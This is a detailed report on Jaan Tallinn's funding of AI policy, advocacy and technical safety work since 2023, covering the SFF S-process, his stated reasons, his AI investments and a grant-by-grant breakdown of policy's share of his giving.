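# Jaan Tallinn's funding of AI policy and advocacy since 2023

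## Who Jaan Tallinn is and how he gives money away

Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer and investor, and one of the largest individual funders of work on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). He was a founding engineer of the file-sharing program Kazaa and the internet-calling service Skype. According to SCAI's *Jaan TALLINN* (2023), a profile for a Singapore conference on AI, he co-founded the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a university research centre, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI and other large-scale risks. His money comes from Skype and from later investments, made as an angel investor and through the Estonian firm Ambient Sound Investments. He also seems to hold a lot of the cryptocurrency ether, since he tied his giving to its price. Kahn (2020), in *He’s worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, called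 him the technology investor who had arguably done the most about the threat from AI, though he was far less well known than Elon Musk.

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model much more capable than its predecessors. Tallinn's money has since reached think tanks, campaign groups and some organisations that want AI development paused. It is hard to tell whether he moved away from technical research (work on making AI systems safe, or on measuring what they can do) and toward policy and advocacy, because he publishes mainly totals and leaves most of the individual funding decisions to other people.

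### The pledge and the yearly totals

In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, Tallinn committed in 2020 to give 20,000 times the year's lowest price of ether in each year from 2020 to 2024. In 2024 that price was $2,100, so he owed $42 million. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* reports $51 million in endpoint grants, plus $2 million for administration and software. "Endpoint grant" is his term for money counted when it reaches the organisation that uses it, rather than when it enters a fund. The distinction is not always strict in practice, as *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* notes that $1.9 million of that year's figure went to bodies that pass grants on to others.

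| Year | Lowest ether price | Commitment | Endpoint grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | about $2M | $4.3M |
| 2021 | $718 | $14.4M | $22M |
| 2022 | $994 | $19.9M | $23M |
| 2023 | $1,190 | $23.8M | $44M |
| 2024 | $2,100 | $42M | $51M |

The first row comes from *Jaan Tallinn’s 2020 Philanthropy Overview*, which puts the total at about twice Tallinn's minimum commitment. The five years add up to roughly $144 million, about two thirds of it in 2023 and 2024. The pledge does not explain the jump in 2023. The commitment rose by a fifth from Tallinn's *2022 Philanthropy Overview* to his *2023 Philanthropy Overview*, while the giving nearly doubled. Some of that may be bookkeeping, because the 2021 overview left out a substantial charitable project that Tallinn said he might report retroactively, either the next year or in 2024.

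He posted each year's overview in April or May of the following year. The pledge ran through 2024, and he does not seem to have published an overview for 2025. In April 2025, he did disclose that he had made over $4 million in endpoint grants in the first quarter and had promised at least $10 million to that year's main grant round.

None of the five overviews divides the money by cause. They refer readers to a page on Tallinn's website that lists grants by date. The page had no way to sort them, so a reader of the 2023 overview posted a list of that year's ten largest grants. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), an outsider's breakdown of the 2025 grant round, put about $29 million of $34.33 million under AI and about $2.5 million under biosecurity. But the AI category includes both a mathematician working on alignment theory and a group lobbying Congress, so the breakdown doesn't show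 how much went to policy.

### How the S-process sets an amount

Much of the money Tallinn gives goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF, which describes itself as a "virtual fund", gathers applications, organises their evaluation and recommends grants, which the donors then pay. It began in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that Tallinn's donations had financed. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher who co-founded that charity, set up SFF with Tallinn's support and co-developed its evaluation method, the S-process (the S stands for "simulation").

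In each round, SFF invites a group of Recommenders to evaluate applications. Each Recommender estimates the marginal value of funding each applicant, meaning how much good the first dollar would do and how quickly the value of each further dollar drops. The Funder, usually Tallinn, makes similar estimates of how much he values letting each Recommender direct the next dollar. An algorithm then simulates the allocation by going through the Recommenders in turn and sending money wherever that Recommender's figures are highest (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). The Recommenders debate the results, change their figures and rerun the simulation until the last meeting ends. The Funder can then make final adjustments.

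In an invented example, a Funder has $400,000 to give in blocks of $100,000. A research lab and a policy campaign have applied, and two Recommenders, Anna and Boris, have scored each successive block.

| Score for each block | First $100,000 | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, for the lab | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Anna, for the campaign | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Boris, for the lab | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Boris, for the campaign | 9 | 8 | 6 |

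Suppose the Funder trusts Anna more than Boris and gives her three turns to his one, in the order Anna, Boris, Anna, Anna. Anna funds the lab first because she values its first block at 10 and the campaign's at 7. Boris funds the campaign. On her next turn, Anna values a second block for the lab at 4 and a second block for the campaign at 6, so she funds the campaign even though the lab was her favourite. On the final turn, she values the campaign's next block at 3, so she funds the lab again. Each applicant gets $200,000.

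If the Funder instead trusts Anna and Boris equally, they alternate. The first three turns go as before, but Boris takes the fourth, and he scores the campaign's third block at 6 and the lab's second at 2. The campaign ends with $300,000 and the lab with $100,000. The Funder has shifted $100,000 from research to advocacy without forming an opinion of either applicant. The split would be the same if the Funder had kept his original weighting and Anna had raised her score for the campaign's third block from 3 to 5, so someone reading the published amounts could not tell which had happened.

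Real rounds show the same falling values. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025) reports SFF's simulation of what a further $5 million or $15 million would have funded after the 2025 round. SecureBio, a biosecurity charity, would have received $780,000 from the first $5 million but only $170,000 more from the next $10 million. By contrast, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), which tests what AI models can do, would have received $220,000 at first and then another $990,000.

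Recommenders take turns and do not vote, so one enthusiast can be enough to secure a recommendation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund warned readers not to take its recommendations as the average opinion of the group. The 2025 round had six Recommenders on a Main Track, three on a Freedom Track focused on concentrations of power, and three on a Fairness Track focused on people whom AI might leave behind. A simulated Recommender, built from the average of all their figures, allocated a further share. According to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit long concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, received a recommendation of $1.61 million. The Freedom Track supplied $1.56 million of this, and the six Main Track Recommenders together supplied $46,000.

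The same announcement suggests how unequal the weighting can be. Freedom Track Recommenders directed $13.99 million, although SFF had expected $2 million to $4 million. They directed about $4.7 million per Recommender, compared with $2.5 million on the Main Track and $0.6 million on the Fairness Track. Tallinn's weights probably explain much of the difference, though the totals also include his final adjustments.

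### The other channels

Speculation Grants are for urgent requests. According to *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) updated in February 2025, about 40 people called Speculators shared a budget of roughly $20 million of Tallinn's money, up from $4 million initially. A Speculator can approve a grant within a week. SFF later subtracts the grant from the amount the S-process recommends. For example, an organisation that received $50,000 early and is then recommended for $200,000 gets another $150,000. If the recommendation is below $50,000, the organisation keeps what it has already received.

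An applicant needs one of these small grants to be sure of being considered in the next round. Recommenders can add an application that lacks one, but they rarely do, and over 95% of the applications they evaluated in past rounds had received one. Speculators gain or lose budget according to how the next round's Recommenders rate their choices. In SFF's example, a Speculator named Alice starts with $200,000 and approves a $50,000 grant. The Recommenders judge that grant to be as valuable as $33,000 would be if every dollar did as much good as the round's best dollar. If Tallinn sets the pot for repaying Speculators at three times the total of such valuations, Alice gets $99,000 back and finishes with $249,000. Over time, the Speculators therefore come to include more people whose taste agrees with the Recommenders'.

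Lightspeed Grants was a fast-turnaround programme that ran alongside SFF's second round of 2023, with its own evaluators and Tallinn as its largest Funder. *Launching Lightspeed Grants* describes "venture grants" for applicants who needed money quickly, which Speculators could pay for from their existing balances. At Tallinn's request, SFF included the programme's $9.62 million in its announcement for that round, so the round's published total of $21.29 million includes grants chosen by two different panels.

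In 2025 SFF added Matching Pledges, in which the Funder promises money on condition that the recipient raises outside donations. Tallinn called it an experiment to get applicants to fundraise more widely, because SFF's funds were "getting ridiculously contested". Applicants who opted in received a boost in the algorithm. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that small donors gave $1.8 million in its winter campaign and SFF matched $1.6 million. About $9.7 million of the $34.33 million that SFF recommended in 2025 depended on recipients finding other donors first, so the recommended total may exceed what was paid.

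The Initiative Committee, which started in 2024 and takes no applications, is the funding channel that involves Tallinn most directly. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* lists the members as Tallinn, the SFF advisors Critch and Eric Rogstad, and two to five anonymous voters at a time, who approve or reject each grant. Tallinn and Critch wrote the committee's priorities. Its 28 listed grants for 2024 total about $16.6 million. The largest was $4 million to MILA, an AI institute in Montreal. If all of the money was paid out within the year, it made up about a third of Tallinn's endpoint total.

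Tallinn also gives money outside these channels. In 2023 he granted $1 million to the physicist Max Tegmark's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology before the S-process had finished. The Recommenders' figure for the same group was later $223,000. He also backed the AI Safety Fund, which leading AI companies and several philanthropies set up in late 2023 with over $10 million for safety research, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

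### How much of the choosing is Tallinn's

Tallinn has considerable control over the S-process, though most of it is indirect. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) draws up the list of possible Recommenders with its Funders, and Tallinn or an SFF advisor picks the Speculators. He publishes his priorities before a round. SFF says these guide the evaluators, but it lets them support work outside the list and expects that they sometimes will. A round can also be limited to one subject. SFF ran one in 2024 solely for tamper-resistant hardware that could enforce rules on AI chips, and for 2026 it announced separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, all with Tallinn as Funder.

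He has more freedom over the size of the budget. According to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, the first round of 2023 distributed $21 million, against an estimate of $10 million. The main round of 2026 came to $63.64 million, against an upper estimate of $28 million, but that total also includes money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who had joined as a second Funder.

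Tallinn mostly does not choose among individual applicants himself. If policy groups take a larger share of SFF's grants after March 2023, he may have wanted that and weighted the Recommenders accordingly. The Recommenders may also have changed their minds, or different people may have served as Recommenders. Or the applicants may have changed, since a policy group founded in the months after GPT-4 could not have applied in 2022. The best evidence of Tallinn's own preferences is the grants he made with the fewest intermediaries, through the Initiative Committee and on his own account.

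## What Tallinn has said about his reasons

Tallinn was worried about AI long before GPT-4 and was already discussing how to regulate it in 2019. His opinion of the AI companies changed more. He had tried to influence them as an investor for over a decade, but in spring 2023 he said publicly that this had failed.

### Influence from the inside

In 2009 Tallinn spent four hours in an airport restaurant with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, whose essays argued that AI smarter than humans could wipe them out. Tallinn looked for holes in the argument and didn't find any. In *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, an April 2023 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said he then sent Yudkowsky's group some money, but thought it mattered more that he could repeat the argument to people who would listen to a founder of Skype. The Cambridge centre and FLI came out of those conversations.

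He also invested in AI companies, hoping that his name would "get a foot in the door". He approached Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, at a conference, and later became an investor in the company and a member of its board. He avoided majority stakes because he didn't want to speed the companies up. He told founders that he was investing his own money and had no boss. If a founder felt uneasy about a defence contract, for example, Tallinn could take the founder's side and give up the profit, which is harder for a venture capitalist who manages other people's money.

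In *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018*, from a conference of effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), Tallinn described how his views on AI had become more complex and which kinds of organisation he preferred to support. A 2019 Palladium interview with him about AI risk was titled *‘We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power’*. So he was considering a central part of his later policy agenda more than three years before GPT-4, although "might" is much weaker than what he said in 2023.

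### "Plan A failed"

By April 2023 Tallinn had put more than $100 million into more than 100 startups. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023), he explained that he had wanted to "displace money that doesn't care" but had concluded that "Plan A failed". He said people in the industry were concerned in private but avoided acting on it in public. His example was FLI's open letter that March, which called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Neither Anthropic nor the other AI labs he had funded signed it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that as a matter of policy the company doesn't sign petitions.

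Tallinn called Anthropic much more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen, and he praised Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for being explicit about the dangers. He did not accuse the labs of bad faith, but he thought the differences between them were small next to the risk that all of them were taking with everyone's lives. He told The Cognitive Revolution that lab leaders kept agreeing that they would need to coordinate, be careful and perhaps pause, but never said when. Part of the point of the letter was to ask, "how about now?"

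He also guessed that each tenfold increase in the computing power behind a new model carried a 1% to 50% chance of killing everyone, and that such increases were coming every 6 to 18 months. Taking the geometric mean of his range, about 7%, he said that after five or six more increases humanity would be more likely dead than not. His arithmetic is slightly off, because at 7% each, six increases carry a combined risk of about 35%, and it takes ten to pass one half. Five or six would be enough if each carried a risk of about 12%, still well within his range. Either way, by his argument the risk accumulates with every training run, and a more careful lab can only slow the accumulation.

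This helps explain why he turned to governments, and to computing power in particular. Training a leading model took so much computing power that only a few organisations could do it, and their energy use was hard to hide. Tallinn compared it to nuclear weapons. Enriching uranium takes a lot of energy in a few visible places, but the material is much harder to track afterwards. Similarly, a government can find a huge training run more easily than copies of a finished model. He told Semafor that the best thing governments could do was cap the computing power that developers may use for training.

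The six-month limit in the FLI letter was tactical. The drafters included it in some versions and removed it from others. They finally kept it because people could always say a short pause would have been fine if labs ignored a call for an indefinite one, and because everyone would learn that a pause was possible if labs did stop for six months. Tallinn also hoped that worried people would discover how many others were worried. FLI's earlier letters had drawn at most about a thousand signatures, and this one drew tens of thousands within days.

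Three years later he said that the deadline was partly meant to make it obvious that no pause would happen without government intervention. Hindsight may have slightly changed his account, since in April 2023 he still thought the letter might lead to an actual pause and was careful not to play down the chance.

When the host asked what the six months would be for, much of Tallinn's answer was about technical research. He mentioned interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, and was interested in the tests for dangerous capabilities that the Alignment Research Center in Berkeley was developing. He wondered whether labs could run such tests throughout training instead of training "blind" as they were then. So when he gave up on Plan A, he wanted a slowdown partly to give technical researchers time to catch up, and he gave no hint that he wanted to fund less of their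 work.

In May 2023 he and the heads of major AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. It contained no specific policy proposal.

### The priorities he published

By May 2024 Tallinn had published a list of his top priorities for reducing the risk of extinction from AI. The notes to an interview that month on Manifold, physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, link to it. The proposals for restraining AI development included data-centre certification, speed limits, a global off-switch, liability laws, labelling requirements and veto committees.

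The hardware proposals follow from the argument he made in 2023. Certification would help a government know where large training runs can happen, a speed limit would slow their growth, and an off-switch would let someone shut the machines down in an emergency. Liability laws would give companies a reason to be careful by making them pay for the harm they cause. Labelling would let people know when they are dealing with AI. A veto committee could stop a training run its members thought too dangerous.

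These are all policies, though some need engineering before a government could use them. An off-switch, for example, is not much use if the owner of the chips can disable it, so a grant for tamper-resistant hardware could count as technical research and still support the policies on this list.

Tallinn came closer to ranking his priorities in a comment under his 2023 overview. He liked a reader's suggestion for a different kind of project, but replied that the top priority was to "(quickly!) slow down the extinction race", which would leave time for "more deliberate interventions". He added that projects he could be confident would do more good than harm were surprisingly rare. If he applied the same order to his grants, efforts to slow the race would come before most research, but he was answering one suggestion and did not mention his budget.

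In an online exchange, apparently in 2025, a critic told Tallinn that the list's proposals were too soft. He argued that companies could find loopholes in certification schemes and speed limits, and that a veto committee would give a false sense of security, because supposedly independent boards at several labs had already failed to restrain those labs. He preferred liability laws but said industry lobbying had made them harder to pass. He also suggested funding local coalitions to block the construction of data centres. Tallinn didn't defend the list, saying it was more than a year old and "in bad need of an update", and he forwarded the criticism to the people drafting one. Other people therefore do some of the writing, and the published list may not reflect Tallinn's current views.

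Tallinn was also showing applicants his priorities ahead of grant rounds before GPT-4 was released, so the fact that he gives guidance does not by itself indicate a shift. *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open*, a forum post about the second round of 2021, directed applicants to a statement of what he was more interested in funding. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* presented his guidance as areas for applicants to consider, and the 2026 announcement used the same wording.

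The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) aims for the 2026 round are much broader than Tallinn's list. Its separate round on human self-enhancement is the furthest from a policy of restraint. For that round, SFF argued that smarter and healthier people might keep pace with AI, and it asked for technical and philosophical research. The organisers wrote these reasons, but the money is Tallinn's, so he evidently funds a good deal that is not on his list.

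### From legislators to the public

Tallinn gave his fullest recent account in Manifold's *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk* (2026), which he and Hsu recorded in late April. By then he had reduced his message to "no self-sustaining AI, please", meaning AI that can build and maintain its own infrastructure and improve itself without human help. To show how this might happen, he described an AI company that replaces its staff with AI until even the chief executive is gone, and then keeps operating. In this scenario, as more companies do the same, the economy serves people less and less, and data centres eventually outbid farms for land. He did not think any such detailed story was likely to come true exactly as told. He offered it as an answer to people who say that someone could always pull the plug, and said that humans tried that with COVID and the virus is still going.

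He described the race as a game with four players. The AI companies, he said, had little free will, because each needed to release its best model quickly to keep revenue and investment coming in. He considered the US government the strongest player, but said much of its economic advantage came from those companies. He thought China's government said reasonable things, though he couldn't tell what was behind them. The rest of the world, he said, was "asleep at the wheel". He also saw some hopeful signs. Anthropic had delayed the release of its Mythos model, which he called the first serious counterexample to his view that companies would not regulate themselves. Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also called in January for some kind of slowdown.

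Hsu then asked how much of his strategy was aimed at the public and how much at elites. Tallinn said this had changed over time. At first he supported the few small groups that existed and tried to make the subject respectable, especially in universities. Later he talked to legislators, directly or through FLI. That effort "really hasn't gone far with this US administration", so he was now moving toward building public demand for rules, which would make it easier for politicians to act. The difficulty, he said, was that people in the West disliked AI but didn't think about it much, so they would call it bad if asked about it but wouldn't mention it if asked what was bad.

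Tallinn rejected the tactic of campaigning about jobs in the hope that action on jobs would also reduce the risk of extinction. He thought campaigners should say what they are actually worried about, while admitting that the other problems are real. He wanted a broader coalition because the people who had chosen to work on AI safety were not very typical. He also liked public demonstrations of AI, and thought the tool OpenClaw did more good than harm because it shows what AI agents can do. By then FLI had published a second appeal, in 2025, which called for wide support from scientists and society before anyone rushes to build superintelligence.

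When an interviewer asked Tallinn to compare MIRI's campaign for an international treaty with PauseAI, a protest group, he didn't choose between them, but said that governments first needed to understand how much trouble they were in. He supports slowing down AI development, but he did not endorse either organisation's methods in that answer.

Tallinn doesn't seem to have said that he was moving money away from technical research. The change he described to Manifold was from persuading legislators to persuading the public, both of which count as policy and advocacy. He did say that much of the safety community's research had turned out to help the companies build more capable AI, so it was hard to know whether a project would do good or harm. He also said that people concerned about AI safety were now thinking more about how to help society through the coming period. Someone who believes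 this might well fund less technical research, but any such shift has to be inferred from his priorities and his grants.

Tallinn's statements are better evidence of what he believed at a given time than of why a particular group got money, because the S-process leaves most of those choices to others. He also chooses his words partly for their effect. He told Manifold that he avoids giving his probability of catastrophe because he doesn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, and would say only that the world might be about 80% doomed if he stopped working on the problem. He may also hold back other views, such as doubts about groups he has funded.

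### His shares in AI companies

Critics often ask why someone so worried about AI invests in it, and much of their case comes from Tallinn's own statements. He says no lab can slow down alone, because it would only drop out of the race. He also says Hassabis once hoped to build a comfortable lead and then use it to work on safety, but that this stopped working after OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI appeared. Yet Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million. He told Semafor he had mixed feelings about investing because he welcomed a safety-focused lab but also thought "this is proliferation".

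His investment may also have helped Anthropic in ways that money from an ordinary investor would not. A backer known for fearing that AI could cause human extinction makes a new lab look responsible, which can reassure engineers who would otherwise stay away. Investing could also make it harder for him to criticise the lab. Together, worried investors give the industry a set of safety-minded supporters, even if each can say that the founders would have found the money elsewhere.

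In the online exchange about his priorities, Tallinn partly conceded this. He called it a fair criticism from the perspective of functional decision theory, which holds that a person should choose as if setting the policy for everyone who reasons the same way. The concession is significant because he had earlier written, under his 2022 overview, that he swears by the theory. But he denied that AI would have come much more slowly without him. He said that prominent founders have no trouble raising money, and that venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic from the start if he had stayed out. His giving also grows with his wealth, and he thinks it is needed most if AI advances quickly, which is when AI shares are likely to be worth most, so the shares are a kind of hedge for him.

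The reply is fairly convincing about the money but less so about whether investing signalled approval of Anthropic. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who had declined a chance to invest in the company, said in the same discussion that he hadn't relied on functional decision theory. He mainly wanted to avoid signalling approval of Anthropic and becoming biased in its favour. Tallinn said that signalling approval had worried him too, and that he had discussed the investment with Yudkowsky at the time. He said sympathetic investors might have helped Anthropic recruit, though he wasn't sure. He still didn't think it was obvious that the world would be better if he had refused to invest.

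His reasons for investing have also shifted, from gaining influence over the companies to, mostly, what he can do with the proceeds. In April 2023 he told The Cognitive Revolution that he had bought into the companies doing fundamental AI research for influence and not to make money. In the later exchange he described his policy as, roughly, "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". By 2026 he saw little influence left. He had turned down a board seat at Anthropic because it would have been a conflict of interest with his work at FLI, and he told Manifold that individual investors had less and less say as the company grew. He had played no direct part in the Mythos delay, and he didn't think he could make a company do something it didn't want to do.

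When a commenter in the same exchange asked whether he had taken any profit out of Anthropic yet, Tallinn called illiquidity a big constraint on his giving and admitted that his policy doesn't work well if powerful AI arrives very soon. He does not seem to have said whether he has since sold any of the shares. In April, Hsu suggested that his stake was worth about $10 billion, but the figure was an AI system's estimate and Tallinn didn't confirm it. If that estimate is roughly right, a tenth of the stake would pay for his 2024 grants almost twenty times over.

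## What the grant records show

Tallinn has not said that he moved money away from technical research, so that claim has to be checked against the grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes a list of the grants it has recommended since 2019, with the payer, recipient and amount of each. The list doesn't give each grant's subject, so the count by subject below is this report's own.

### How the count works

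A grant counts as policy and advocacy if the recipient works mainly on AI laws, standards, governance research, journalism or campaigning. Grants to groups that advise governments on catastrophic risks in general, including AI, also count. Technical research covers work on making AI safe, tests of what models can do, and programmes that train people for either. Hardware for checking how AI chips are used has its own column. The total also includes grants that fit none of these columns, such as those for biosecurity, forecasting, funds that pass money on, and experiments in public deliberation. No grant is split between columns, and Matching Pledges count in full.

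Three organisations are hard to classify as policy groups. The AI Futures Project writes forecasts of AI development for policymakers and the public. Palisade Research runs experiments on dangerous AI behaviour, largely to inform the same audience. MIRI used to do mathematical research and now argues for an international halt. The first policy share in the table excludes all three, and the second includes them.

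| Round | Tallinn's total ($M) | Policy and advocacy ($M) | Policy share | Share with the three added | Technical research ($M) | Chip hardware ($M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, first | 9.5 | 1.7 | 18% | 18% | 2.1 | – |
| 2021, second | 8.9 | 1.5 | 17% | 17% | 0.9 | – |
| 2022, first | 8.7 | 1.3 | 15% | 15% | 2.3 | – |
| 2022, second | 9.5 | 0.4 | 4% | 4% | 3.2 | – |
| 2023, first | 20.1 | 1.5 | 8% | 8% | 9.4 | – |
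| 2023, second, with Lightspeed | 17.2 | 3.1 | 18% | 22% | 7.5 | – |
| 2024, main round | 19.9 | 8.1 | 41% | 46% | 4.0 | – |
| 2024, chip hardware round | 2.7 | – | – | – | – | 2.7 |
| 2024, Initiative Committee | 16.6 | 3.7 | 22% | 22% | 5.0 | 0.9 |
| 2025 | 34.3 | 13.0 | 38% | 52% | 6.6 | 0.2 |
| 2026, main round | 34.1 | 7.5 | 22% | 27% | 7.5 | 5.5 |

Policy funding was $3.2 million in 2021 (17% of Tallinn's SFF money), $1.8 million in 2022 (10%), $4.7 million in 2023 (13%), $11.8 million in 2024 (30%), $13.0 million in 2025 (38%) and $7.5 million in 2026 (22%). The 2026 amount was more than double the 2021 amount, but policy's share had fallen most of the way back to its 2021 level.

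### Policy grants before GPT-4

Tallinn was already paying for policy work in 2021, much of it in Britain. The largest recipient was Alpenglow, the company behind the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that advises the government on extreme risks. Alpenglow was recommended for $2.8 million over three rounds, more than half of the policy money in 2021 and 2022. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then based in Oxford, was recommended for about $840,000, and a parliamentary group on future generations for $171,000.

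Alpenglow has no grant in the second round of 2022, which is the main reason that round's policy share dropped to 4%. That makes the round a poor baseline, even though it was the last full one before GPT-4. The 2025 share is more than eight times the share in that round, but a little over twice the 2021 share.

### 2023: mostly technical, with the first pause grants

Technical research fared better in the first round of 2023 than in any other round in the table. The Alignment Research Center's evaluations team, which later became METR, was recommended for $3.2 million. FAR AI, a safety research group in Berkeley, was recommended for $3.1 million in two grants, and Redwood Research, another Berkeley lab, for $1.1 million. An S-process round takes six to eight months, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, so most of these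 groups had probably applied before GPT-4 came out.

The full list leaves out most of the second round's Lightspeed grants, so a count based on it alone puts policy's share of the round at 14%. Adding the missing grants, which are in the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) announcement of the round, raises the share to 18%. They include $404,200 for AI safety litigation, $250,000 for a Campaign for Responsible AI, and what seem to be Tallinn's first grants through SFF for pausing AI: $88,900 for Holly Elmore's "AI Moratorium Movement", $30,000 for another moratorium project and $20,000 for PauseAI.

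FLI was a second Funder in that round and funded most of the established policy groups. It paid $769,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, $365,000 to The Future Society and $252,000 to the Oxford China Policy Lab. Tallinn gave the three a total of $72,000 through the S-process. With FLI's money included, policy made up about 24% of the round, so the share of Tallinn's own money that went to policy probably understates how much the evaluators wanted to fund it. Even so, the combined share had only returned to about its 2021 level.

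### 2024: the share doubles

The big change came in the main round of 2024, and the clearest example is the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a lobbying group in Washington. In 2023 the S-process and Lightspeed recommended $420,000 for it, but it could keep the $600,000 Speculation Grant it had already been awarded. In 2024 it was recommended for $1.6 million in the main round and another $1 million from the Initiative Committee.

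Even without the large grant to the Action Fund, policy would have taken 35% of the round. The recommendations included $1.1 million for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and more than $500,000 each for the Safe AI Forum, the Tarbell Fellowship for journalists and the Foundation for American Innovation. They covered 27 policy recipients, compared with five in the first round of 2023. Only five of the 27 had been recommended for a policy grant from Tallinn through SFF in 2021 or 2022. This fits the idea that the applicants changed, since there were now far more policy groups to fund. But it doesn't rule out a change in what Tallinn or the Recommenders wanted, because new groups also form when they expect someone to pay for them.

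The Initiative Committee is a better guide to Tallinn's own preferences because he votes on it. Its policy grants included:

- $1.2 million in two grants to HitRecord, the media company founded by the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, for an AI safety project
- $500,000 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together Chinese and Western scientists
- $400,000 for the Institute for Security and Technology
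- $300,000 for the AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans about AI and lobbies for regulation
- $300,000 for the Center for AI Safety to do research relevant to the US agency that runs export controls

These and the Action Fund's $1 million make up most of the committee's 22% policy share, which is about half that of the year's main round. If Tallinn had been pushing reluctant evaluators toward policy, the committee's share would probably have been the higher of the two. But the comparison is rough, because one technical grant, the $4 million to Mila for "Safe AI for Humanity", was almost a quarter of the committee's money. Without that grant, the policy share would be 29%. With it, the share would still be about 30% if the count included $1 million for the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public input into AI, and a $200,000 gift to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz.

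### 2025: the same pattern across the tracks

Policy funding peaked in 2025. The AI Policy Institute was recommended for $1.6 million, up from $142,000 in the previous main round. RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center was recommended for $1.0 million, and the Action Fund, GovAI, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Tarbell Center for between $750,000 and $800,000 each. The three borderline organisations affect the policy share more in this round than in any other. The AI Futures Project was recommended for $2.0 million, MIRI for $1.6 million and Palisade for $1.1 million, and including them raises the share from 38% to 52%.

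The breakdown by track in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's announcement suggests that the Freedom Track wasn't responsible for policy's large share of the grants, although that track spent far more than planned that year. The Main Track Recommenders directed 35% of their money to policy, and the Freedom Track directed 37%. The much smaller Fairness Track directed almost 60%, including $318,000 for GovAI. The simulated average Recommender gave policy 45%. All the panels favored policy, though Tallinn had a say in who sat on them and how much weight each got.

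Recommenders funded applications outside their track's subject. The Freedom Track Recommenders directed $14.0 million, but applications flagged for freedom, including those also flagged for fairness, received $11.8 million in total. At least $2.2 million of the money these recommenders directed therefore went to applicants who hadn't asked to be considered under freedom.

The track did make a difference to MIRI, which got almost all of its recommendation there and little from the Main Track. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, and its president, Nate Soares, were both Main Track Recommenders that year and may have stood aside when MIRI came up, which would help explain the small amount. The named Recommenders had also changed since the year before. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists the blogger Scott Alexander, Benjamin Todd and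 Deger Turan for the Main Track, none of whom is named for that track in 2025. Policy did about equally well with both panels, which makes it less likely that a few individuals caused the rise.

### Chips that could enforce an agreement

Some of the money for technical work went to tools that would mainly be useful to governments. The 2024 hardware round funded flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. These are devices built into or around an AI chip that could check what the chip is doing and stop it from breaking an agreed rule. Two countries that had agreed to limit training runs could then verify that both were keeping to the limit without trusting each other or handing over their code.

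The round totaled $4.1 million, with $2.7 million from Tallinn, $1.0 million from FLI and $0.4 million from the entrepreneur Blake Borgeson. Tallinn's money was for three engineering companies, Amodo Design, Earendil and TamperSec, while FLI's was mostly for university teams. The Initiative Committee approved another $900,000 for prototypes.

In 2026 this area became one of the largest in Tallinn's giving, with $5.5 million recommended across five projects. Oath Technologies was recommended for $2.7 million, more than any other recipient of his that year. Atlas Computing was recommended for $2.0 million, the third largest sum after Oath's and METR's. Three smaller projects made up the rest.

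If this work counts as technical research, policy's share fell from 38% in 2025 to 22% in 2026. If it counts as policy, the share was about 38% in both years. The table keeps it separate from policy because the engineers are doing technical work and the chips might never be used in any agreement. But an off-switch and limits on computing power were on Tallinn's list of policy priorities, so it would be misleading to read the 2026 figure as a loss of interest in them.

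### 2026: a second Funder and different policy groups

The 2026 round opened with Tallinn as the only Funder, and Moskovitz joined later. The listed grants total $34.1 million from Tallinn and $29.0 million from Moskovitz. Tallinn's total was almost the same as in 2025, so the growth in the round came from Moskovitz.

Many recipients were recommended for money from both Tallinn and Moskovitz, often in very unequal amounts. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, was recommended for $3.0 million from Moskovitz and $671,000 from Tallinn. Moskovitz's recommended share was also larger for the Oxford China Policy Lab, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. PauseAI Global was recommended for $1.0 million from Tallinn and $480,000 from Moskovitz. METR, the AI Futures Project, GovAI and the Tarbell Center were recommended for money from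 Tallinn alone.

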